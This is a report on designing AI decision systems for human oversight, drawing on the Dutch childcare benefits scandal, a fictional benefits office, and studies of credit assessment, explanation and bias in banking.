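Regulators can investigate and impose fines, courts can rule a system unlawful, and legislatures can change the law behind it. In 2020, for example, a Dutch court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI, another government risk-profiling system, breached the European Convention on Human Rights. Organised public pressure has no legal force, but it can push regulators, courts and legislatures to act.

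In the childcare case, all four requirements failed, but not at the same time.

| Requirement | What went wrong | When | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observability | The tax authority gave the regulator false information about nationality | July 2017 to April 2019 | The regulator visited the office and questioned its director |
| Predictability | The office did not correct the model for statistical bias | While the model ran, 2013 to 2019 | The 2022 analysis showed whom it had singled out, too late to help them |
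| Explainability | Staff could not see why the model had selected a case, and parents could not find out what they had done wrong | While the model ran | The government published the model after parliament asked for it |
| Directability | The National Ombudsman called the treatment of parents disproportionately harsh in 2017, but it continued | Until 2019 or 2020 | The courts became less strict in 2019, and the office shut the model down in July 2020 |

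The highest administrative court began only in 2019 to consider whether a repayment was proportionate to what the parent had done wrong (Verfassungsblog, 2021). The government resigned in January 2021, and the regulator fined the tax administration €2.75 million that December.

Newer laws give some authorities more power, but mostly over a different kind of system. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026). *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes two US state laws. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report serious safety incidents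 within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require large developers to report them within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

None of these powers would have covered the Dutch model, a specialised tool that a government office used on its own data. Data protection law ended the model's use. Lenders also have to follow credit laws.

### Disclosure without power

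Sceptics argue that registers, audits and reports change little if nobody has to act on them. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring algorithms, provides some evidence for this view. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that the law has had limited effect, partly because employers can decide for themselves whether it applies. The city's guidance also lets a vendor pool data from several employers, which could hide the differences that Bommasani and colleagues found between positions.

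Disclosure also does not change an organisation's incentives. According to Amnesty, the Dutch tax authority had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection. Officials who read the Ombudsman's criticism in 2017 therefore had a reason to keep reclaiming benefits.

But the Dutch case also shows that disclosure can help when it reaches a body with the power to act, and that such a body needs accurate information. The childminding agency and the nursery had no power to stop the model, but their complaints led to an investigation by a regulator that did. The regulator could do little with its powers while it had false information, which the benefits office corrected only after 21 months.

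Observers disagree about how badly the system failed. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe, said in *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021) that the failings were serious and involved all branches of government, but that the rule of law had eventually worked. The inquiry summarised in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision* concluded more harshly that all three branches had been blind to their unjust treatment of citizens. Both accept that the protections came late. A correction in 2020 helped a family that had to repay tens of thousands of euros in 2014 much less than a prompt one would have.

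A disclosure rule would be more useful if certain results required a response. For instance, if one group's success rate fell below four-fifths of another's, and the gap was too large to be due to chance, the rule could give the organisation 30 days to justify the difference or suspend the system. The rule would need a regulator with the staff to check the figures and the authority to order a suspension. It would also have to specify how to group the decisions, since pymetrics would have passed if judged on its pooled figures.

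## Combining the requirements across component, team and society

A regulator can suspend an unfair benefits model only if the benefits office can report how the model treats different groups. The office can do that only if its staff record the outcome of every case and its software keeps those records. A society-level requirement therefore depends on the team's work and the AI component's functions. The four requirements also depend on one another and sometimes conflict.

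### How the requirements depend on one another

People can direct a system only if they see what it is doing while they still have time to act. Suppose a benefits office uses a system that checks applications and sends refusal letters at five o'clock, and a caseworker needs 20 minutes to check a doubtful refusal. A warning at ten to five shows the caseworker the doubt, but leaves too little time to check the refusal before the letter goes out. *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) therefore requires a system to draw attention to a problem early enough for the operator to intervene effectively. McDermott and colleagues wrote the guide for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, to turn findings about teamwork into requirements that engineers can use.

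People need a history of observing a system to predict its behaviour. Suppose the system misreads 5% of self-employed people's accounts. After handling ten applications from self-employed people, a caseworker has a 40% chance ($1 - 0.95^{10}$) of having met at least one error. After 50, the chance is 92%. These figures assume that the caseworker finds out about every error. If ten caseworkers handle five of these applications each, each caseworker has only a 23% chance of meeting an error, but the chance that at least one of them does is again 92%. A shared log of corrections can therefore help a team anticipate failures that its members would be slow to notice alone.

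McDermott and colleagues define predictability as a forward-looking extension of observability. This definition captures how predictability depends on observability but blurs the difference between them, because a system could announce every step in advance and still treat identical applications differently. Their guide covers this problem by separately requiring the system's behaviour to be consistent and to match the operator's expectations.

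An explanation is most useful when a prediction has failed. Suppose a caseworker expects the system to approve a nurse on a modest salary, and it refuses. The explanation is that the income register counted the nurse's pay twice after a change of employer. The caseworker can correct the figure and watch for other applicants who have just changed jobs. Without the explanation, the caseworker might decide that the system is too harsh on nurses and start overriding correct refusals.

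A single explanation doesn't show how often the register makes this mistake, so it cannot replace a history of cases. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which explanations did not reliably help people judge when a system would succeed or fail.

### Settling conflicts between the requirements

#### More display against workload

McDermott and colleagues want a system to show its goals, status, progress, difficulties and intermediate results, and to interrupt people only when appropriate. A caseworker with 40 applications in a seven-hour day has ten and a half minutes for each. If every application comes with four warnings that each take two minutes to check, two and a half minutes are left for the decision.

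The office can rank warnings by how likely the information is to be wrong and how much harm the error would do. If an income figure has a 3% chance of being wrong and the mistake would cost the family €2,400, the expected cost is €72. If an address has a 20% chance of being out of date and correcting it would cost €10, the expected cost is €2. The income figure justifies a warning, while the address can go in the log. The office should count costs to the family as well as its own, or it will rank overpayments above wrongful refusals.

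McDermott and colleagues also suggest that the system keep a model of the person's work so that it can judge when to interrupt. Holding all but urgent warnings until the caseworker closes the current file is simpler and requires no monitoring of the caseworker.

#### Detailed reasons against gaming

If the office checked every claim for more than 140 hours of childcare a month and told families so, some would claim 139. Banks have a similar worry about applicants who learn how a credit score works. But if the office keeps all its rules secret, families cannot challenge a refusal.

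One way to settle this is to separate the choice of which claims to check from the decision to refuse a claim. The threshold for checks can stay confidential as long as an auditor can see it and staff also check a random sample of claims below it. The reasons for a refusal should not be confidential. The office can make them harder to game by confirming the facts independently, for instance by comparing the claimed hours with the nursery's records.

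#### Detailed reasons against privacy

In *The FATE System Iterated*, De Boer, Vethman and colleagues describe a privacy problem they met while building a decision-support system. Most of them work at TNO, where Peeters and colleagues developed the twelve-part scheme. One explanation method, the foil tree, explains a prediction by contrasting it with a different outcome, which can reveal a record from the training data. In a system for people with diabetes, that record could belong to a real patient, and an unusual combination of age and test results might identify the patient even without a name.

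They solve this by generating synthetic patients, having the encrypted model classify them, and building the explanation from those patients alone. This delays the answer by only seconds. However, the synthetic data could be more realistic, and the method does not yet work for text. A benefits office may have an easier option, which is to tell a family that their income was €3,200 above the limit, without describing another family that qualified.

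#### Easy redirection against stable behaviour

De Boer and colleagues also applied FATE to court cases, where it suggests five earlier cases similar to the one a prosecutor is working on. A prosecutor who thinks FATE has put a case in the wrong category can propose a different one. FATE saves this preference and changes how it groups cases. Two prosecutors with the same case could therefore see different precedents.

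FATE limits the problem by keeping personal preferences separate from the shared model. Only users in a "researcher" role can change the shared model, after seeing the combined feedback. A benefits office could similarly require more review for changes that affect more people. A caseworker could correct one family's income immediately, but a change in how the system treats seasonal work would need testing, approval and an announced start date. Personal preferences suit a search for precedents better than benefit decisions, because families in the same circumstances should get the same answer from every caseworker.

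Some rules about human control also do not transfer between kinds of work. McDermott and colleagues say that a system should not stop operators from exceeding its normal limits when they judge it necessary. A pilot might need to do so in an emergency, but a caseworker who exceeded the legal limits on a benefit would make an unlawful payment. The benefits system should pass such a case to someone with the authority to make an exception. McDermott and colleagues expect designers to adapt the requirements, since not all of them apply to every system.

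#### Adaptation against predictability

The same guide requires a system to behave predictably under all circumstances and to be able to adjust its behaviour for different operators. No system can fully do both. In *Requirements Engineering Framework for Human-centered Artificial Intelligence Software Systems*, Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2023) ask developers to specify whether a model will learn continuously during use or change only through updates. A model that changes only through updates is easier to plan around, as long as it continues to receive them.

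The timing of updates matters too. Suppose developers finish four improvements over a 12-week period, one at the start of each of weeks 1, 4, 7 and 10. Each improvement prevents five errors a week, but every release causes 40 extra errors while caseworkers adjust. The office can release each improvement when it is ready or release all four together in week 10.

| Plan | Errors prevented by the end of week 12 | Errors while adjusting | Net result |
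|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate releases | 5 × (12 + 9 + 6 + 3) = 150 | 160 | 10 more errors |
| One combined release | 20 × 3 = 60 | 40 | 20 fewer errors |

After week 12 both plans prevent 20 errors a week, so the combined release stays 30 errors ahead. This lead depends on how well caseworkers cope with a larger change. If the combined release caused more than 70 errors while they adjusted, separate releases would be better. An urgent correction, such as one that stops wrongful refusals, should not wait in either case.

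Chen and colleagues give a more general reason to calculate this way. They argue that developers should judge an AI system by the results of a whole sequence of interactions with people, because an action users prefer at the time can lead to worse results later. For example, a question from the system may annoy a caseworker today but prevent a month of wrong payments.

### Tracing one need through the levels

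In this fictional example, a benefits office wants anyone wrongly refused a benefit to be able to find out and have the refusal corrected, whether or not they complain. They can find out only if they understand the reason for the refusal. The refusal is corrected only once they receive the money, even if the office has already amended its record.

The designers first study how the office works. The National Academies committee recommends doing this through field observation and interviews with practitioners, and McDermott and colleagues advise interviewing at least three to five experienced people in each role. The office would interview caseworkers and appeals staff. It should also interview refused applicants, whom designers could easily leave out if they followed a guide written around the system's operators.

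The designers then write duties for the caseworker team, work out what the component must do to make each duty possible, and set a test for each one. The office would have to defend the numbers chosen for the tests.

| Duty of the team | Function of the component | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Tell refused applicants which facts led to the refusal and how to challenge it (explainability) | Reason codes, each linked to a rule and to the figure that triggered it | At least 18 of 20 refused applicants can state the reason and the next step after reading their letter |
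| Have a second caseworker review each challenge using what the office knew at the time (observability) | Stored inputs, with their sources, dates and the version of the model | Staff rerun 100 old refusals and get the original result every time |
| Tell applicants when they will get an answer, and keep to it (predictability) | A deadline for each challenge, with an alert before it passes | At least 95% of applicants get an answer on time |
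| Correct the mistake and pay what the office owes (directability) | A way to reopen a case that recalculates the benefit, pauses any debt collection and keeps both versions | Testers plant errors in 50 dummy cases, and all 50 end with the right payment |
| Find other people affected by the same mistake (observability and directability) | A search for refusals with the same reason code and data source | Testers put one faulty source into 30 dummy cases, and the search finds all 30 |

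The links between the columns also help the designers later. If reviewers cannot reproduce an old refusal, the designers know to check the stored inputs and the model version. If someone proposes a function that supports none of the duties, such as a confidence score for every postcode, the designers can ask why the office needs it.

All five tests could succeed and the office could still fail to meet the original need. Suppose it refuses 10,000 people in a year, of whom 500 challenge the refusal and 200 win. The office then reviews a random sample of 400 of the 9,500 unchallenged refusals and finds that 24 (6%) were wrong. This suggests that about 570 of the unchallenged refusals were wrong, with an error range of roughly 350 to 790. By this estimate, the office corrected only about 26% of its wrongful refusals (200 of 770).

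This is a test at the level of society, and the office can also use its results to decide what to do next. If 15 of the 24 wrong refusals have the same reason code, the office can reopen every case with that code without waiting for complaints. Because managers may prefer not to find 570 more people to pay, someone outside the office should be able to check the sample.

The designers will probably have to revise the table after a trial. Ahmad and colleagues tried their framework on a project to improve 360-degree video for virtual reality. The team could not identify some requirements at the start, partly because it was hard to explain how the AI would respond to the available data. The benefits office might likewise discover only in a trial that one reason code covers two different mistakes.

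### Tools for combining the requirements

Several tools can help with parts of this work, and the guide by McDermott and colleagues is the most direct way to turn interviews with staff into written requirements. Designers interview experienced workers for about 90 minutes each, sort the answers under ten themes, and adapt the guide's general requirements to their own system. The themes include observability, predictability and directability, as well as directing attention, calibrated trust and common ground. Explainability has no theme of its own, and requirements to explain errors come under observability.

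Some of the general requirements are impossible to test as written. For example, nobody could show that a system is predictable "under all circumstances". The benefits office could instead require that repeated runs on 100 stored cases give the same results. The research behind the requirements is also getting old. MITRE's *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* rests on a literature search from 2016 and 2017, which predates agents built on language models.

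Team design patterns describe recurring ways for people and machines to share work, so that designers can reuse them. Sherson, Rabecq and colleagues compare four broad patterns: a human out of the loop, on the loop or in the loop, and "hybrid intelligence". They also note risks such as resistance from users and loss of skill among employees. A more specific pattern for the benefits office might have the system recommend, one caseworker decide, and a second review any challenge. Staff can discuss a concrete pattern like this before anyone builds the software, but it does not specify what the second caseworker must see or how quickly a review must happen.

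A quality model lists the properties of a good system and ways to measure them. In *Toward a Quality Model for Hybrid Intelligence Teams*, Dell'Anna, Murukannaiah and colleagues (2024) began with a survey designed for human teams and asked researchers which of its 22 properties also suit teams that include AI. They arrived at seven main attributes, divided into 16 narrower ones. Several of these would help fill the team row that Peeters and colleagues left empty. For instance, shared knowledge of each member's strengths and weaknesses supports predictability. Participants also asked whether an algorithm update counts as a change in team membership, a useful way to think about an update that caseworkers have to get used to.

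The evidence for the model is thin. Fifty researchers joined the first session, but only 15 completed the questionnaire, and only five of them rated any given property. Dell'Anna and colleagues later ran competitions in which 24 groups wrote 48 scenarios about teams that worked well or badly. The groups rated how much each attribute affected the outcome, from 1 to 5. In the bad scenarios, mutual dependency had the highest average rating (3.96), followed by clarity about the team's structure (3.87). Autonomy averaged only 2.40 in the good scenarios. These ratings show what the participants considered important, but the scenarios were imaginary, and each had to include at least one attribute rated 4 or 5.

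The model also measures a team's performance by its users' satisfaction. This works badly for benefits decisions, because an applicant may be unhappy with a correct refusal and a manager may be happy with a wrong one.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) is an assessment catalogue written for the German research organisation Fraunhofer. It covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each dimension, a developer analyses the risks, sets objectives that are measurable where possible, lists measures to achieve them, and then argues that the system has met them. The developer must also address trade-offs in this argument, such as the one between security and transparency. For five of the six dimensions, the catalogue has a separate section on controlling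 changes over time. But it assesses one application at a time, so it is less suited to finding a mistake that many organisations share.

FATE differs from these tools because its developers tried to build several of the properties into one system. It has three kinds of user. A "subject" is the person whose case it is, a "consultant" is an expert such as a prosecutor, and a "researcher" studies patterns across many cases. In the court application, the researcher might work for the prosecution service, a law faculty or a campaign group. The researcher role gives FATE a possible link to society that most decision-support systems lack.

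FATE's explanations show which words put a case in a category. In one example, removing words about a shooting with a sawn-off gun would change the category from murder to manslaughter. A prosecutor could use this to spot a superficial classification, because Dutch law distinguishes murder from manslaughter by premeditation, which a gun does not establish. De Boer and colleagues also tested FATE's suggestions for 100 non-violent cases with male defendants and 100 with female defendants. Violent cases made up 3.0% of the suggestions for men and 4.1% for women, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

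The FATE paper acknowledges that user feedback that moved a case to another group worked less well than earlier research had suggested. The study also had no labelled data or record of user interactions with which to evaluate the results, and it based the planned workflow on an interview with one legal expert. FATE therefore shows that developers can combine explanation, correction and checks for bias in one design, but not that combining them improves decisions.

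| Tool | Most useful for | Main gap for the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| McDermott and colleagues' guide | Turning interviews into requirements for the component and team | People who are subject to the system but do not operate it |
| Team design patterns | Agreeing who does what, and when | Thresholds and tests |
| Dell'Anna and colleagues' quality model | Finding weaknesses in how the team works | Refused applicants' ability to challenge a decision |
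| Poretschkin and colleagues' catalogue | Assessing one application, including its fairness and security | Effects of many systems together |
| FATE | Seeing how several functions could fit together | Evidence that it improves decisions |

The office could use the MITRE guide for interviews, a pattern to divide the work, and the Fraunhofer catalogue to check for missing risks. Using all five in full would probably not be worth the effort. Designers often ignore this kind of advice. Morey, Walli and colleagues observe in *Towards Joint Activity Design Heuristics* (2023) that forty years of extensive design guidance have not had a large-scale impact.

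### How well the twelve-part scheme holds up

Researchers have tested several of the four requirements separately, but those tests do not validate the twelve combinations. A fair test would give similar design teams the same brief, have half of them use the scheme, and count how many later problems each half had anticipated. The lack of such a test is part of a wider problem. Chen and colleagues report on a workshop with 70 participants, about half from machine learning and half from the social sciences. The barrier to progress they named most often was insufficient theory of how people and AI interact.

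Not every system needs all twelve combinations to the same degree. A warehouse robot's route may need no public explanation, although the public may still care about injuries to workers. The component and team rows also overlap. Peeters and colleagues put a system's explanation to a refused applicant in the component row, even though it involves a person. Separate rows are still useful because they make designers specify both what the software stores and what the staff do with it. The scheme seems to work best as a list of twelve questions, to which designers can answer "not needed" if they give a reason.

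Responsibility for the society row is less clear. Peeters and colleagues note that ways of monitoring and redirecting AI, such as investigative journalism, are developing without coordination, and argue that these should be an integral part of AI design. But a developer cannot design independent journalism, and an office should not choose who scrutinises it, so it makes more sense to divide the work. The developer can build in records that outsiders can check, the office can publish its error rates and respond to problems, and a regulator can compare offices and order changes. Journalists and campaigners would stay independent of all three.

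In FATE, for example, this division matters because only users in the researcher role can balance legal, ethical and policy conditions against the system's usefulness, and their settings apply to everyone else. If the prosecution service alone held that role, it would set the rules for a system that its own prosecutors use. A law faculty with the same access could provide a more independent check.

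A system could also meet all four requirements and still be wrong or unfair. Suppose a benefits system refuses every application with a missing signature, tells applicants so in advance, explains each refusal, and lets caseworkers reopen cases. It would be observable, predictable, explainable and directable, but the rule might still deprive thousands of eligible families of money. Peeters and colleagues include accuracy and fairness among their design goals. Designers therefore need to treat the four requirements as ways to pursue such goals, and set separate targets for the goals themselves.

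Security has a weaker place in the scheme. Peeters and colleagues mention "secure by design" only as an example of an approach that considers people's well-being. But meeting the four requirements can create security risks. Storing inputs leaves more data to steal, and someone impersonating a parent could use a function for reopening cases to redirect a payment. The benefits office would have to verify who is asking before it changes an account number, although none of the twelve combinations would prompt it to do so.

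## Credit assessment inside the lender

Credit assessment means judging whether an applicant is likely to repay and on what terms to lend. Researchers have interviewed the people who do this work and run large experiments with bank staff and members of the public. This evidence is enough to fill in the component and team rows of the twelve-part scheme in some detail.

The fullest account of the workflow is *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow et al., 2025), a German study of consumer loans of up to about one million euros. The researchers, most of them from the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, started with published sources, held a roundtable with 13 experts, and then interviewed 19 experts in 13 sessions. Ten of the 19 worked for lenders, in jobs ranging from management to auditing and IT. The other nine included debt counsellors and representatives of the financial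 regulator BaFin and of Schufa, the credit bureau that German banks usually consult. The study is good evidence of how people in the industry describe their work, but weaker evidence of how well they do it, because the researchers did not compare the results of human and automated decisions.

According to the interviewees, a bank combines its own rating, which covers income, spending and account history, with the credit bureau's score. If-then rules set by management turn the result into a traffic-light signal. Green means the front-desk advisor should generally approve the loan, and red means the advisor should reject it. Yellow means the system has no clear recommendation, so a risk analyst reviews the file. The interviewees said these systems do not use machine learning.

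Suppose an applicant has left their job with €32,000 in severance pay and will receive a pension of €2,400 a month starting in ten months. They spend €2,000 a month and want to borrow €9,000 over three years, which would cost €280 a month. The severance pay easily covers ten months of spending and instalments (€22,800), and the pension covers both after that. The figures are invented, but an advisor told Züger and colleagues about a couple in a similar position who fitted no existing rating system.

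### Entering the application

The bank's online form has one field for monthly income. The applicant has no salary, so they could enter zero and probably get a red light. They could also spread their severance pay over ten months, enter €3,200, and probably get a green one, but that figure overstates their later income by €800 a month. Even if the rules behind the light are consistent, the result depends on how the applicant interprets the question.

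The form would be more predictable if it listed what counts as income, and more explainable if it included the bank's reason for asking. It should also show applicants which figures the bank will use (observability) and let them correct a figure or report something that does not fit (directability). A banking expert complained to Züger and colleagues that online forms have no free-text field, so they do not fully capture some applicants' situations. Adding a field would not be enough, though, because if-then rules cannot use a paragraph about severance pay, so a person would have to read it.

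In a branch, that person is the front-desk advisor. Züger and colleagues call this the interface role, in which a person helps the applicant enter information correctly. The advisor needs to see the entries before the applicant submits them, know which questions applicants often misunderstand, explain what each one means, and be able to start a manual application if the applicant's circumstances don't fit the form. An online applicant has to do most of this alone. Züger and colleagues warn that further automation could make applicants responsible for the quality of the data without giving them the knowledge they need.

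The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed online loan applications and found that shorter, simpler language and explainer videos helped customers understand them, according to Credit Connect's *FCA calls for an improvement to digital loan processes* (2025). Such changes would help an applicant who misread the income question, but not one whose situation fits none of the available answers.

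### The score and the traffic light

Suppose the applicant enters zero and the light turns red. The advisor cannot tell from the colour alone whether the problem is missed payments or an empty income field. The advisor's screen should therefore show the main inputs, with the source and age of each. The bank's own part of the result should be easy to explain, because a rule-based system can show which rule applied. The bureau's score is harder to explain, because the bureau calculates it from data the bank may not hold. The advisor also needs to be able to correct an input and rerun the rules, and to know in advance when managers will change them.

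The team depends heavily on the yellow light, which signals to the advisor and the analyst that it is the analyst's turn to act. Züger and colleagues recommend this kind of handover as good practice for other complex decisions. However, the system shows yellow when the recorded facts give no clear answer, so it can miss cases where the facts seem clear but are incomplete. A recorded income of zero, for example, produces a red light, and no analyst is due to look at the file. The bank could catch some of these cases by also showing yellow when the facts look incomplete, for instance when an applicant reports no income but has recently received a large deposit. To estimate how many applications are still wrongly marked red, analysts could review a random sample of the red files without seeing the colour, much as the fictional benefits office sampled its unchallenged refusals.

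### What staff know and may change

*Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021) describes a large Dutch bank that withheld details of its mortgage model from the employees who used the results, to keep them from gaming it. These were middle-office employees, who assess applications behind the scenes. They saw a traffic-light colour for an application, but not the details of how the model worked or reached its results. The model was a simple statistical one with about ten variables, and the bank used it alongside its older business rules. The study drew on 13 interviews with 21 employees at three large Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities.

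The bank's worry was reasonable, because an employee who knows that an income of €2,000 turns a red light yellow might be tempted to round up €1,950. But employees cannot notice that a result rests on a mistake if they know nothing about how it was reached. Kuiper and colleagues do not report whether anyone had gamed the model, or whether withholding the details affected decisions. The bank could compromise by showing staff the inputs and the main reason for a result while hiding the exact thresholds. It could also log every figure that an employee changes after seeing the colour, and look for employees whose changes often turn a light green.

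The same study shows that banks do give reasons for a system's output to staff whose job is plainly to check it. At one bank, money-laundering investigators could see which features had contributed most to each alert. A front-desk advisor who is supposed to spot unusual applicants needs similar information.

Kuiper and colleagues also asked which of ten types of information about an AI system matter to supervisors. The supervisors said all ten, including how the bank trains the people who give explanations. Of the two banks that answered about consumer credit, one agreed and the other chose only six, leaving out items including the reasons for particular outcomes and the system's accuracy. The gap may be smaller than it looks, since the bank's interviewees may have known the regulations less well. Kuiper and colleagues interpret the difference to mean that banks tend to think of explaining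 the model, while supervisors also want the processes and people around it explained. This is close to the distinction between the component and the team.

Accounts differ on how far staff may depart from the recommendation. According to HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a later summary of the German research, when the data are clear, front-desk staff have no authority to decide and do so only in exceptional cases. According to the original study, front-desk staff and especially analysts may overrule the system. Some advisors start a manual process when the system will not accept accurate data. One advisor had never imagined that the bank could give a mortgage to parents on parental leave until a colleague accepted the explanation and suggested processing the application by hand.

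Züger and colleagues propose this "special case handling" as a distinct human role, and the applicant with severance pay needs it. But the parents got their mortgage partly because the advisor happened to ask the right colleague. If the bank wrote down which circumstances justify a manual application, the outcome would depend less on luck.

Züger and colleagues list 14 other influences on how well staff can do this work, seven to do with people and seven with technology, as well as outside pressures such as labour shortages. They do not measure the size of any effect, but several would clearly matter in this case:

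- Staff often misunderstand the system. Some who used it every day called it AI, while managers explained that it followed fixed rules. An advisor who thinks that the system is intelligent might assume that it has already considered the severance pay.
- Bonuses and promotions can change how much risk people take. An analyst whose bonus depends on the total amount lent has a reason to approve the loan, and one judged on the accuracy of forecasts has a reason to be careful.
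- If staff fear serious consequences for a wrong decision, they may be reluctant to depart from the recommendation.
- Experience makes analysts faster, but it can also mislead them. One advisor described colleagues who refused a business customer because another business in the same sector had once defaulted.

HIIG adds that no individual or institution has a complete overview of the process. Züger and colleagues suggest appointing someone to oversee all of it and keep the others informed.

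### The analyst's second look

If the advisor understands the applicant's situation and sends the file to a risk analyst, the software should show the analyst the severance agreement and the pension notice as well as the zero in the income field. It should calculate the applicant's monthly balance the same way each time, show the calculation, and let the analyst change assumptions such as the pension's start date.

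The analyst can consider extra criteria and decide largely independently of the system, so the four requirements also apply to the analyst's own judgement. The advisor needs to know that the analyst has the file, when to expect an answer, and what reason to give the applicant. A financial researcher told Züger and colleagues about a lender that would refuse even a consumer loan if an employee had a bad gut feeling, although everything else looked good. An applicant refused for that reason has nothing to correct, as they would if a figure were wrong.

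Gut feelings can also bring prejudice into the decision, and people may not remove prejudice already in the recommendation. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested both problems for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy, 705 from banking and 706 from human resources.

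The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. In the lending version, each applicant received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and then decided how much to return to the lender. On average they returned 108. The researchers used the results to train "generic" models, whose inputs included gender and nationality, and "fair" models, which left them out.

The professionals then chose between two applicants in each of 12 pairs. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. About a third decided alone, a third with advice from the fair model, and a third with advice from the generic one. Those in banking earned more if an applicant they had chosen returned more money. The researchers warned the generic model's users that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and showed them how each characteristic affected an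 applicant's grade.

| | What the model favoured | What the professionals' choices favoured |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | Women and Germans |
| Fair model | Neither gender nor nationality | Germans, with no clear gender preference |
| Generic model | Men, and to a lesser extent Germans | Men and Germans |

Human oversight did not correct the discriminatory model, even though its users had received a warning and an explanation. They were as likely to follow its advice as the fair model's. The fair model reduced gender bias, but the professionals' preference for Germans remained.

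Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The generic model still shifted their choices against women, though a bank might take such a low figure as a sign that its staff were thinking for themselves. Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either model every time.

The task was quite unlike ordinary lending. How much someone returns in a game reflects generosity as well as reliability, and participants had to choose one of two strangers, whereas a bank can approve both or neither. An analyst with an applicant's full file would have better grounds for overruling a model, but would also see more details that could trigger a prejudice.

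In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, Gaudeul and colleagues found that people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether decisions had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. A bank could do this by recording the reason for every override and comparing several months of overrides across groups of applicants.

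### Telling the applicant why

If the advisor had accepted the red light, the applicant would have received a refusal letter and had to work out from it that the bank never considered the severance pay.

The FCA published an experiment on how well different explanations help people do this. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, asked 8,860 UK adults to judge five made-up credit decisions by an algorithm, and paid them for right answers. Two of the decisions were correct. The other three were wrongful refusals, each with a different kind of error:

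- Wrong input: the algorithm's data included a debt collection account that the applicant did not have.
- Too much weight on one fact: the algorithm refused someone because of past debt collection accounts alone, ignoring an income of £180,000 and low use of available credit.
- A relevant fact left out: the algorithm did not consider an applicant's income of £280,000.

Each participant saw one of four types of explanation. The first row of the table gives the percentage of participants who judged correctly with the simplest type, and the other rows give the difference from that figure in percentage points.

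| Explanation | All five decisions | Wrong input | Too much weight on one fact | Relevant fact left out | Felt confident about challenging errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the data available to the algorithm, with sources and averages | 82% | 92% | 77% | 51% | 72% |
| Only the facts the algorithm considered, with their importance and effect | −3 | +2 | −6 | −11 | +6 |
| The facts considered, with importance, effect, sources and averages | −4 | +2 | −6 | −15 | +4 |
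| The same, plus the exact decision rule | −7 | 0 | −18 | −20 | +4 |

Most people spotted the wrong input whichever explanation they saw, and a shorter list of facts helped slightly. People were worse at spotting the two errors in the algorithm's logic when the explanation told them more about that logic. Belton and colleagues suggest that when people are given a rule, they check whether the algorithm followed it and stop asking whether the rule makes sense, but they did not design the experiment to test this hypothesis. Yet people who were told more about the logic felt more confident about challenging errors, so a bank that only asked customers whether they liked its letters could easily choose a worse one.

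The experiment cannot show whether any of the four explanations is better than none, because every group received one. A decision counted as correct if it matched a simplified model's prediction of missed payments, so the errors of logic are partly a matter of opinion. All the errors were refusals, so the results do not show whether people would notice that a bank had offered them a loan they could not afford. Real applicants, unlike the participants, judge their own cases and know more about the finances involved.

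The applicant with severance pay faces the kind of error that participants found hardest to spot. If the bank wrote "Your monthly income is €0 and our minimum is €1,500", it would describe the rule accurately, but the applicant might conclude that nothing had gone wrong. The bank would probably do better to list the facts it used and then ask whether it had missed any other money, such as severance pay or a pension about to start. Belton and colleagues did not test a question like this, so the bank should test it before relying on it.

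The bank also has to decide who will handle the applicant's reply. The advisor who takes the applicant's call should be able to see the letter and the file, explain the reason in other words, say when a decision will come, and reopen the application. One Dutch bank told Kuiper and colleagues that it was technically able to explain its model to customers, but would first have to learn which kinds of explanation different groups of customers understand. It thought this might require a back-and-forth exchange, which a good advisor already provides.

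### Language models and agents

Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report in *AI's impact on banking* that supervisors' data show a strong increase in European banks' uses of AI between 2023 and 2024, including for credit scoring. HIIG nevertheless wrote in December 2025 that adaptive AI was not yet common in judging creditworthiness. Both can be true, because the number of uses can rise quickly while banks still make most decisions with older systems.

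The European Central Bank's supervisors also held workshops on credit scoring and fraud detection with 13 banks. In its workshop slides, the ECB (2025) reports that human involvement remains central to the banks' processes and that their models do not keep learning once in use. This makes the models easier for staff to predict. However, the banks had no common understanding of explainability. A model that a bank calls "explainable" might come with a chart for developers or with a letter that an applicant can use.

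A language model could help with two weak points in the severance case. It could read a paragraph about severance pay that if-then rules cannot process, and ask the applicant when the pension starts. It could also explain the decision in plainer words. The FCA's *Money Talks* (2025) describes two pilots in which language models seemed to simplify financial concepts accurately and make text easier to read, but testing the output thoroughly required both human experts and automated checks. The pilots concerned guidance for consumers, so they are not evidence that a language model can judge a loan.

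Agents could take over more of the work. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), requested by the FCA's board, found that financial firms mostly still kept people in the loop but were already piloting and introducing more autonomous systems. Mills forecasts that by 2030 many firms could have AI in almost every function, including underwriting (deciding whom to lend to), but expects few parts of financial services to become entirely autonomous.

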